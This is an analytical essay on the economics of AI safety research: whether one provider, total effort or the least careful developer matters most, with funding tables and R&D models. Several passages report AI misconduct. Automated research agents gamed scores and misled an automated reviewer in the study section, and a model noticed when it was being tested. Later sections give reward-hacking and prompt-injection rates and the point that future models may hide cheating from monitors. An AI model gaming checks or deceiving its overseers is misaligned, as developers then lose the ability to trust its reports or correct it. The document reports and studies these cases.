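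| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group drive what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a gratuitous advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
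| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In a further test, the best methods did better than the original model in nearly all of Chen and colleagues' simulated conversations.

For comparison, 28 human researchers each had up to eight hours to propose methods for the same benchmarks. All had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and Chen and colleagues implemented and scored them. On all seven, the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea, which the agents surpassed after 6.4 hours on average.

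Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents tried roughly 150 methods for each failure, and picking the highest of many noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. Researchers at frontier companies, with more time and resources, might also have proposed stronger ideas. The agents had little to beat on three of the seven failures, because no human idea for those three both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

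The size of the agents' lead also depends on which figures one compares. On deception, Anthropic compares the agents' average of 85% of the gap with an average of 20% for six human researchers. But if safety research is best-shot, only the best proposal counts. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method for deception did 20% better than the best human proposal, which is a much smaller lead.

Chen and colleagues report that all ten of the best methods also lowered scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The capability check missed these drops. It had so few test questions that it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Another version of the paper has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, and claims only that the methods "largely" preserve capability.

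Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have replicated the study so far, although the code is public. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) found in *A3* that another automated agent could reduce sycophancy, political bias and jailbreaks. Wen and colleagues found that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. But both studies came at least partly from the same Anthropic fellowship programme, so neither is an independent check. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in a headline that Wen and colleagues' results had "vanished in production", so success on a research task may not carry over to a company's own systems.

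### Who can run this kind of research

The August study gives only limited support to the idea that automation favours whoever has the most computing power. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960. *Good Ideas Are Already Abundant* (2026), a commentary on the study, points out that the $4 excludes the GPUs that train the models. But at half an hour each, training the study's 1,601 methods would take only about 800 hours on one GPU, which is within reach of many university groups.

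The research was cheap because each failure already had benchmarks and showed up in short tests. Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only when an agent works on a task for days, so that testing one method could take many long runs. Computing power would then be a much larger advantage. Failures that nobody has noticed yet have no benchmark to improve on, and more computing power alone would not solve that problem.

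One of their experiments did depend on access to an unfinished frontier model. They had Claude Sonnet 5, a somewhat weaker model, try to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 before it had gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The audit covered only the ten failures, and Sonnet 5 had used that same audit to improve its solutions, so the result is weak evidence about alignment in general. No outsider could have run the experiment without Anthropic's permission, however many GPUs they had. For research like this, access to unfinished models is a stronger reason for concentration than computing power.

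The agents also relied heavily on published research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one technique published in 2023, and on power seeking, 95% used a family of published methods called preference optimization. This fits the claim that a good method needs to be discovered only once. However, the published methods came from several teams, and when Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. They tried this only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Starting the agents from a human researcher's idea made no clear difference, but the agents with and without such an idea had read the same human-written literature.

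### Whose problems a lone provider solves

A company that pays for its own research will start with the failures that worry it most, and its solutions may work only on models like its own. The August study is mildly reassuring about the second problem. Chen and colleagues tried the methods on larger models, and four of the ten tests used a model from a different developer. One method that the agents found on Meta's Llama also reduced power seeking in Microsoft's Phi, which has 4.7 times as many parameters. All of these were fairly small language models, so the study does not show that the methods would work on systems of a very different design.

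It is harder to rely on one provider to choose which problems to study. Anthropic acknowledges that the ten failures were narrow compared with those in production, and that the study did not measure, for example, political bias. A government mainly concerned with how AI behaves in its own language or under its own laws cannot count on a foreign company to prioritize that.

### Checking the work of one provider

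Other developers and governments would also have to trust the provider's claim that its methods work. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that automated research could lead a developer to mistake a dangerous system for a safe one and release it, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. They wrote before the August study, so their criticism concerns the general approach.

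They argue that much of alignment research has no clear test of success. Researchers cannot safely release a powerful system to see whether it causes a disaster, so they have to judge how much indirect evidence, such as a test of honesty, reveals about its behaviour. When developers train agents on human approval, the remaining errors tend to be ones that human reviewers miss. Agents that share the same training may also make the same mistakes, so ten papers that agree may be much weaker evidence than they seem.

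Suppose each of ten papers concludes that a system is safe and has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and they are all wrong if it is, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%.

Relying on one organisation makes this problem worse, though Bowkis and colleagues do not discuss how many organisations should do the research. A single organisation's papers would all use the same family of models, the same reviewers and the same methods. A second organisation would probably not share all of the first one's assumptions.

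Chen and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by choosing failures with existing benchmarks, and they say their results may not extend to research that lacks benchmarks. Even so, they found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by luck, and in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a method that broke the rules. The monitor that confirmed the cheating ran on Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it might share their blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

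Outsiders can use the public code to repeat the experiments on small models, but they need Anthropic to give them access to repeat the one on the unfinished Opus 4.8. Results are therefore hardest for them to check on the most capable systems, where mistakes could do the most harm.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI's Superalignment team came close to the concentrated effort that the best-shot argument recommends. OpenAI announced the team in 2023 to build the automated alignment researcher described above, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report in *Fortune* that the company never kept its promise on computing power.

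This problem differs from the underspending in Olson's theory. A company may be willing to pay for safety research one year and find a more valuable use for the same chips the next. A sole funder can end the research, and developers elsewhere who were counting on the results have no say. A single case cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that a large public commitment does not guarantee the research will be done.

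The line of research did survive. Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner co-wrote both OpenAI's 2023 paper on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones and the 2026 study by Wen and colleagues at Anthropic on the same problem. The new team could build on the earlier findings because they were public. It also had frontier models to work with, because OpenAI was not the only company that had them.

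## The case that total effort counts

People who hold the summation view see AI safety as many problems rather than one. Each result builds on earlier ones and nobody knows in advance which approach will work, so every competent programme adds to the total, whoever runs it, and the total is what counts. They expect useful research to outlast the team that produced it, as some of the Superalignment team's did. Since each party acting alone pays only for what it gains itself, the total will be too small unless funders share the cost.

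### A long list of problems

In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries, including government officials and researchers from rival AI companies, met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical safety research. The document they produced, *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), has three parts. Risk assessment covers measuring how likely and how severe a harm is. Development covers building systems that behave as intended. Control covers monitoring a system after its release and stepping in when it misbehaves.

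A second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, led to a new edition. Its main change is a fourth part on societal resilience, which means preparing society for AI failures and misuse. The 2025 edition covered this in a subsection of about one page, but the contributors gave it more weight because incidents kept increasing despite efforts to prevent them. They also added a companion report on AI agents, with ten principles such as giving an agent only the access it needs. The new edition no longer has a separate heading for the science of making measurements precise and repeatable.

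The problems on the list need very different skills. One is to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of models that anyone can download and retrain. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering text containing this knowledge from the training data made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning it as methods applied later in training did. Another is to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which needs biologists and cooperation from suppliers. A third is to find out how chatbots affect their users' mental health, for which the contributors propose cautious trials like those for new drugs. Solving any one of these problems would leave the other two unsolved.

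Some of the problems also depend on each other. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, found that Claude 4.6 often said it recognised when it was being tested, and concluded that its tests could not give reliable evidence of alignment. A developer with an excellent training method would struggle to tell whether it had worked on such a model. Better tests therefore make research on training more valuable.

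A long list of problems does not prove that safety research is a summation good, because each problem could be best-shot. For example, three laboratories might work on three problems where only the best result on each problem counts.

| | Testing | Monitoring | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Laboratory B | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Laboratory C | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Best result | 9 | 5 | 4 |

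Laboratory A has by far the highest total, 14, but the best results on each problem add up to 18. The two smaller laboratories therefore contribute 4 between them, even though each problem is best-shot. They would contribute nothing if A also did the best work on monitoring and misuse, so the summation view depends on no single laboratory covering the whole list well. That is plausible for companies, which start with the failures that worry them most.

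The list is also long partly because the organisers invited suggestions from more than 100 people and tried to be inclusive, which tends to lengthen a list in any field. The two editions are good evidence that experts from competing companies and countries see many open problems, but they don't show how much each problem matters. If one unsolved problem were enough to cause a disaster, extra work on the others would add little protection.

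### Several attempts at the same problem

More programmes can help even when there is only one problem and one solution is enough, because any one programme might fail. Suppose each programme has a 0.30 chance of success, independently of the others. Each then has a 0.70 chance of failing. The chance that three programmes all fail is 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.34, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.66. With five programmes it is 0.83.

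In this case the good is best-shot once the results are known, because only a success counts and a second one adds nothing, but before then it follows the summation rule exactly. A programme that succeeds with chance p contributes x = −ln(1 − p), and X is the sum of all the contributions. The chance that every programme fails is e^(−X), so the chance of at least one success is 1 − e^(−X). A programme with a 0.30 chance of success adds about 0.36 to X, regardless of who runs it or how many other programmes there are.

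This only works if the programmes fail independently. Suppose instead that they all rely on the same assumption, for example that a model's written reasoning reveals what it is planning, and that this assumption has a 40% chance of being false. If it is false, every programme fails. If it is true, each programme has a 0.5 chance of success. One programme still has a 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 chance overall, but extra programmes help much less than they would if failures were independent.

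| Number of programmes | Independent | Shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.97 | just under 0.60 |

No number of programmes can raise the chance above 0.60, because none of them works if the assumption is false. A funder who already supports five such programmes would gain very little from adding a sixth of the same kind, which would raise the chance only from 0.58 to 0.59. If the sixth had the same 0.30 chance but did not rely on the assumption, the overall chance would rise to 0.71. Even a programme with a 0.10 chance would raise it to 0.62, above the 0.60 limit, if its chance of failure were unrelated to theirs.

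Having many organisations does not guarantee this kind of diversity. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, a theoretical paper on how laboratories choose their projects, points out that many of the ways to approach a scientific problem are public knowledge. Five laboratories that choose separately from the same list may all pick the approach that looks best. A single funder could avoid this by paying for five different approaches. The calculation therefore supports a large and varied total effort, but the money could come from one source.

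The field's history suggests that it is hard to pick the right approach early. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* is a dataset of 323 events in 18 research directions between 2005 and June 2026. A few directions joined the mainstream and others faded. Money and researchers' attention rarely moved together, and one tended to follow the other by years. This is weak evidence about which approaches work, since a direction can fade because it went out of fashion.

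### Nelson's fighter aircraft

The economic case for parallel research comes from studies of weapons development at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) recommended running competing projects in the early, cheaper stages of development. He thought the case was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, when it was very unsure which design would be best, and when a prototype cost little compared with the whole system.

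Nelson published a better-known version in 1961. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, returns to its main example, in which the Air Force wants a new fighter. Building and testing a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The tests have a 0.4 chance of revealing a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor and takes another $100 million and 50 months.

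With one prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million. With two, the chance that both are poor is 0.36, and the expected cost is 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = $88 million. The second prototype more than pays for itself because it makes the expensive outcome less likely, and it also saves about seven months.

| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
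| Two at the same time | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at the same time | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Four at the same time | $96.5 million | 43.9 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

If each month of delay costs the Air Force $1 million, developing three prototypes at once is best. Nelson concluded that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts".

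The last row of the table reflects Scherer's objection that Nelson compared only projects that start together. The Air Force could also build one prototype and start a second only if the first turned out to be poor. This strategy is the cheapest in the table but also the slowest, and it beats the parallel strategies if a month of delay costs less than about $0.5 million. Working in sequence is even more attractive when researchers learn something from each project that helps with the next, while parallel work benefits if the teams can learn from each other as they go.

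Whether to run AI safety projects in parallel or one after another therefore depends on how soon the results are needed. If developers will release dangerous systems in a few years whether or not anyone has made them safe, researchers may not have time to try one approach after another. If developers would wait, researchers could find the same method for less money by running the projects in sequence.

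Running projects in successive batches can be better than running them all at once or one at a time. In one of Scherer's calculations, each project has a 0.05 chance of success and the funder wants a 95% chance that at least one succeeds within six periods. The cheapest plan is to run 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, stopping as soon as one succeeds. In another set of calculations, planning the right total number of projects mattered much more than how they were spread over time, and that total was larger when success was worth more.

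Scherer's most famous case of parallel research is the atomic bomb. The US government initially supported five methods of producing the bomb's material, although in May 1942 it expected each to cost about $100 million. It took four into production. The methods' apparent ranking changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the centrifuge seemed one of the best, but it proved intractable, and the authorities cancelled its production plant less than a year later.

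The bomb project is a good example of experts being unable to tell early which method would work best. It was also one well-funded effort, since a single government paid for all five methods. Its success therefore supports trying several approaches but not having several funders.

### Why companies spend too little

Companies may spend too little on safety research partly because much of the cost is fixed. Suppose a method costs $90 million to develop, however many people use it, and saves a company $1 per user in accident claims. A company with 120 million users would pay for it. If three companies had 40 million users each, none would pay for it, because each would save only $40 million, even though together they would still save $120 million.

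In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout uses this mechanism to explain how competition can reduce safety research. As more companies divide the market, each has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of research. Spillovers to rivals make the problem worse, and economists find that these spillovers are more common for ideas such as algorithms than for other assets.

Trout thinks companies do some safety work, since a more accurate chatbot wins customers. But preventing a rare catastrophe brings no such reliable advantage, and a start-up that needs to grow quickly may not be able to wait for the benefit. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the question's examples of safety research included common, less serious problems such as biased decisions. Trout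 takes this as a sign that research on catastrophic risks is especially neglected, though a survey of opinions cannot measure the size of the shortfall.

The evidence from other industries is mixed. Trout cites a study by Farber and Martin, who found that companies in more concentrated industries invested more in controlling pollution, but later research contradicted it. Trout, whose preferred remedy is compulsory insurance, works for a company that insures AI risks, though he states that it did not fund the research.

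Competition can also lead to too much research. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* uses a simple model to show that some duplication is worthwhile when success is uncertain, but that companies competing for the same discovery may duplicate each other's work far more than they should. This could happen with safety research that has a large commercial reward. The industry might spend too much on making chatbots reliable and too little on preventing catastrophes, and neither mistake would be visible in a figure for total spending.

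Spillovers can even encourage research. The economists Cohen and Levinthal argued that a company needs its own researchers to understand and use what others discover. So a small safety programme might be worth having even if it discovers nothing, because it helps its owner apply the leader's findings.

Fixed costs and spillovers are reasons to share the cost of research, but they don't show that research follows the summation rule. Trout himself suggests concentrating safety research in a single organisation, perhaps an insurer owned by the AI companies. It would pay the fixed cost only once, and nearly all the benefits would go to its members.

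### What funders spend now

The most detailed current figures cover only philanthropy. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a regularly updated guide for people seeking grants, gave these estimates in August 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1,000 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
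| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund, Lightcone Commons and BlueDot Impact | $6 million | $30 million |

These add up to about $540 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. Two smaller funds would add roughly $13 million. If the forecasts are right, giving will more than triple in a year.

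Many of the numbers are best guesses. The estimate for Coefficient Giving in 2025 includes only the grants it made public. The 2026 figure for Longview is double its total for the first half of the year, and the one for the OpenAI Foundation is a guess based on $130 million of grants so far and a plan to give away $1 billion across all causes. The bulletin also includes some money twice, for example when one listed funder gives to another.

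The totals also don't measure spending on safety research. They include everything the funders count as AI safety, such as policy work, training courses and, for the OpenAI Foundation, biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. They leave out government spending and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Total spending on safety research could therefore be higher or lower than these figures.

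The 2026 Singapore edition predicts that investment in AI this year will exceed the GDP of one of the world's 30 largest economies, which implies several hundred billion dollars. The philanthropic total is well under 1% of that. This comparison doesn't show how much safety research would be enough. That would require knowing what the next $100 million would achieve.

A few funders provide most of the money. Coefficient Giving accounts for about three quarters of the 2025 total and more than half of the 2026 total. This is roughly what the theory predicts for a summation good, where the party that cares most pays and others free ride. Such concentration could also make the research less diverse, because programmes chosen by one funder may share that funder's assumptions. Adding more funders may not help much if they support the same organisations. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, named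 Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its principal supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

### When splitting the budget backfires

Supporters of the best-shot view reply that the calculation with three and five programmes assumed each new programme came with its own money. If the budget is fixed, adding programmes makes each one smaller. Each may then have a lower chance of success, or almost none if it falls below the minimum size.

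Suppose a funder can divide $300 million in four ways. The chances in the table are invented, and the programmes are independent.

| Programmes | Chance that each succeeds | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Six of $50 million | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Three of $100 million | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Two of $150 million | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| One of $300 million | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Six small programmes are by far the worst choice, because $50 million is too little for any of them to make real progress. One large programme is also not the best choice, because money beyond its first $150 million would help more if it funded a second attempt. The best size for a programme is the one that adds the most to the sum X per dollar.

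If the programmes tend to fail together, fewer are better. In the extreme case, where both $150 million programmes always succeed or fail together, the second adds nothing. The chance that at least one succeeds is then only 0.55, and the single large programme is better.

This reply is a strong objection to spreading money thinly, but not to pooling it. If six funders with $50 million each worked separately, they would have a 0.11 chance of success. They could raise that to 0.80 by combining their money into two programmes.

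The minimum size probably differs between kinds of research. Scherer finds that when the value of results is very uncertain and a few are worth far more than the rest, the best number of attempts falls as the cost of each attempt rises. Research that requires training a new frontier model would therefore suit a few large programmes. Research on small models may suit many programmes, since Anthropic's automated researchers needed little money to work on well-understood failures.

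Funders make grants of very different sizes. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Manifund made 234 grants totalling $6 million in 2025, an average of about $26,000, while Coefficient Giving's 226 grants averaged about $1.8 million. A typical grant from either funder would achieve nothing on its own if each safety research programme needed $100 million, but the same grants could be a good way to try many approaches if a small team can make real progress.

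### Two measurements that would help

Funders could narrow the disagreement by measuring returns to scale, meaning how a programme's chance of success changes with its budget. They could give several teams the same problem and different budgets, then compare the results. Automated researchers make this easier, because an experimenter can run five agents on a problem and then fifty. The results might not apply to problems without a clear test of success, or to human teams, which become harder to manage as they grow.

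It would also help to know how often different groups' methods fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* makes a conceptual comparison of seven alignment techniques across seven failure modes, the conditions under which a technique may fail to provide safety. It starts from defence in depth, the practice of using several protections so that some still work when others fail. If all the techniques failed under the same conditions, using several would provide no more protection than using one.

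A direct test would apply methods from different groups to the same set of cases. Suppose two methods each fail in 20% of cases. If their failures were independent, they would fail together in 4%. If they failed together in 16%, a developer that already used one method would gain little by adding the other.

Comparing whole research programmes two at a time could be misleading. In the earlier example, where each programme had a 0.30 chance of success, two independent programmes would both fail 49% of the time, while two that shared the doubtful assumption would both fail 55% of the time. Researchers would need to observe several hundred pairs to detect such a small difference reliably. With five programmes, the chance that all fail is 17% if they are independent and 42% if they share the assumption, so a few dozen groups of five might be enough. Few safety problems have attracted five serious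 programmes, so for now funders have to judge diversity by asking which assumptions each programme relies on.

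## The case that safety depends on the least careful developer

Safety research protects the world only if developers use the results. On the weakest-link view, any one developer's system could cause a worldwide catastrophe, so other developers' care does not make up for one developer's neglect. Funders who accept this view may still want to pay for research, but they would judge it by whether the least careful developer adopts the results.

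### The combined risk from five developers

Let r1, r2 and so on up to rn be the chance that each developer's systems cause a worldwide catastrophe over some period, such as ten years. If the developers' failures are independent, the chance that the world avoids a catastrophe is:

(1 − r1) × (1 − r2) × ... × (1 − rn)

Suppose four careful developers each have a risk of 1% and a careless one has a risk of 20%. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.768, so the total risk is 23.2%. The table shows how that total changes. The last column gives the result under a strict weakest-link rule, where the world's risk equals that of the worst developer.

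| Change | Total risk | Strict weakest-link |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 20% |
| The four careful developers halve their risk | 21.6% | 20% |
| The careless developer halves its risk | 13.5% | 10% |
| All five halve their risk | 11.8% | 10% |
| The careless developer becomes as careful as the others | 4.9% | 1% |
| A sixth developer joins, with a risk of 1% | 23.9% | 20% |

A new safety method that halved the risk from each developer that used it would therefore reduce the overall risk by 1.6 percentage points if only the careful developers used it, and by 11.4 points if all five did.

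The product formula gives a weaker-link rule rather than a strict minimum, because every developer's risk counts, though the largest has the most effect. Each additional developer adds risk, however careful it is. Five developers at 1% have a combined risk of 4.9%, ten have 9.6% and fifty have 39.5%. It takes about 22 developers at 1% to match the risk from one at 20%.

Nobody knows these probabilities for real developers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if developers and governments carried on as usual. But a catastrophe in that survey could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, which can fall well short of a worldwide disaster. The experts also assessed kinds of risk, not individual companies, so we can't use their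 answers to judge whether 1% or 20% is realistic for any one developer.

### How much room each developer has to improve

The careless developer matters so much in the example partly because it has more risk to remove. When its risk falls from 20% to 10%, the total risk falls by 9.6 points. When one careful developer goes from 1% to 0.5%, the total falls by only about 0.4 points. But if the careless developer also improved by half a point, from 20% to 19.5%, the total would fall by about 0.5 points, only slightly more than for the careful developer.

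The argument for concentrating on the worst developer assumes that the developer can remove a large risk with ordinary effort, for instance by applying methods that others already use. This is plausible if the company has neglected basic testing, but less so if its systems are dangerous for a reason that nobody knows how to fix. In that case, reducing the risk requires new research as well as more care, and the careless developer may be no easier to improve than the others.

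### When failures are not independent

Developers that use similar methods may fail for the same reason. Suppose five developers each have a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 41% if their failures are independent, but only 10% if they always fail together. For given individual risks, it is therefore better if the failures coincide, since any one of them would cause the catastrophe. Sharing a method can still be dangerous if it contains a flaw that raises everyone's risk. The result is different for research programmes, where programmes that fail together are a poor investment because only one needs to succeed.

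Developers may also learn from a near miss. *Safety Cases* (2024), which explains how a developer could justify claiming that its AI is safe, uses the same formula for the many subsystems one developer might run. It calls the formula "naive" because a developer that catches one subsystem attempting something catastrophic would probably guard against the next attempt. In its extreme example, developers respond to a clear attempt by withdrawing all their AI systems until they have approved the safety case again.

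The same reasoning applies to separate companies. Suppose each of five companies has a 50% chance that its system makes a serious attempt, and each attempt has a 10% chance of success. If nobody reacts to failed attempts, the risk that at least one succeeds is 22.6%. If all five companies withdraw their systems after the first attempt by any of them, the risk is 9.7%. This reduction depends on somebody noticing the attempt and telling the others, and on even the least careful company reacting.

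Other risks come from the combined work of several developers. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes how several groups could together produce a misaligned system too powerful for people to stop. One group might release a system for managing machine learning that is harmless on its own because it lacks some key ability, but dangerous when combined with what other groups have released. Each developer's own risk could then look close to zero even though the total risk was not, and making the least careful developer more careful might not help. Somebody would have to assess what publicly available algorithms and hardware could do in combination.

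### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares safety practice at nine AI companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public sources and a voluntary company survey. Seven independent experts used 37 indicators to grade the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The table gives the overall results and those for three of the six areas.

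| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | F |
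| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

A safety framework is a company's published plan for what it will do if its models become dangerous. Anthropic's is comparatively detailed and includes commitments to outside audits, while DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have not published one. The reviewers saw no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team or a procedure connecting dangerous test results to release decisions. The three companies that failed overall come from the United States, China and France, so no single government could deal with all of them. Rankings also change quickly. In the roughly six months since the previous edition, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

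These grades do not measure the chance of a catastrophe, so Anthropic's score of about eight times Mistral's does not mean that its systems are eight times safer. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in production. Ten of the 37 indicators concern how much information a company shares, so a careful but secretive company would lose marks. A company could also publish an excellent framework and ignore it. The Future of Life Institute itself warns that reassuring public statements from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI differ from how those companies behave.

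The index also covers only nine large companies, which is a problem for the weakest-link view. Their average may describe the industry reasonably well, but the least careful developer could easily be one that the institute didn't grade. The index omits Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, and Nvidia, which also releases models.

The low marks for existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival, raise another difficulty: the leading developers may be careful only by comparison. Their risk might then be much higher than the 1% assumed for careful developers in the five-company example. With four developers at 10% each and one at 20%, the total risk is 47.5%. Halving the worst developer's risk lowers the total to 41.0%, but halving the risk of each of the other four lowers it to 34.8%. The worst developer would still matter more than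 any other single company, but less than the four leaders together. We can't tell from the grades which case is closer to the truth.

### Tests of the models themselves

In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three models from DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. The tests used 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption.

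Only the security result bears directly on safety practice, since a model can be slow or unpopular without being dangerous. The evaluators were also not neutral about the commercial competition. MeriTalk's *CAISI report finds American AI dominates, DeepSeek lags* quotes the US Commerce Secretary, whose department oversees NIST, as calling the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI".

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) states that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write attack software or carry out offensive cyber operations. The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure what those models could do, so the test does not show how well those safeguards would have worked.

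More than one developer has weak safeguards. The data company Scale AI, working with the US centre, put 600 chemistry questions with both legitimate and harmful uses to roughly 30 leading models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models answered in most cases even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. Because the questions also have legitimate uses, a high rate of answers does not in itself prove carelessness. But the researchers found no sign that models refused more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

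Private testers have found much larger differences between models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI for security weaknesses, launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives some of the results:

| Failure | Lowest rate | Highest rate reported |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (cheating to score well on a task) | 0.8%, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 62.8%, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash |
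| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 2.3%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 94.3%, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL |

Google had the best model on one failure and a very poor one on the other. Ranking companies from careful to careless is therefore too simple a way to find the weakest link. If either failure could lead to a catastrophe, the weakest link might be a neglected model from a company that takes great care with its flagship.

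These are rates of misbehaviour in tests, and most such failures would do little harm. They reflect actual practice more closely than grades for published policies do, but neither gives the risks used in the product formula. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, though it is also developing benchmarks with Nvidia.

Government evidence may become harder to get, and without published tests, outsiders will find it harder to identify the least careful developer. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the US centre, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models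 in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared.

### How one developer's neglect affects the others

Economists who study security have long worried that one party's neglect discourages others from taking precautions. Brookings' *Interdependent security implications for homeland security policy and other areas* gives the example of airlines that screen luggage for bombs. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags perfectly is still at risk from bags transferred from other airlines, which it does not inspect. Each airline therefore has less reason to screen unless the others do too.

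The product formula shows how strong this effect would be among AI developers. If nobody else posed any risk, a developer that cut its own risk of causing a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5% would lower the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. If another developer had a risk of 20%, the same effort would lower the total by 0.4 points, because in a fifth of cases the catastrophe would happen anyway. The gain would shrink to 0.05 points only if the other developer's risk were 90%. One moderately careless rival is therefore a weak reason for a developer to stop reducing its own risk.

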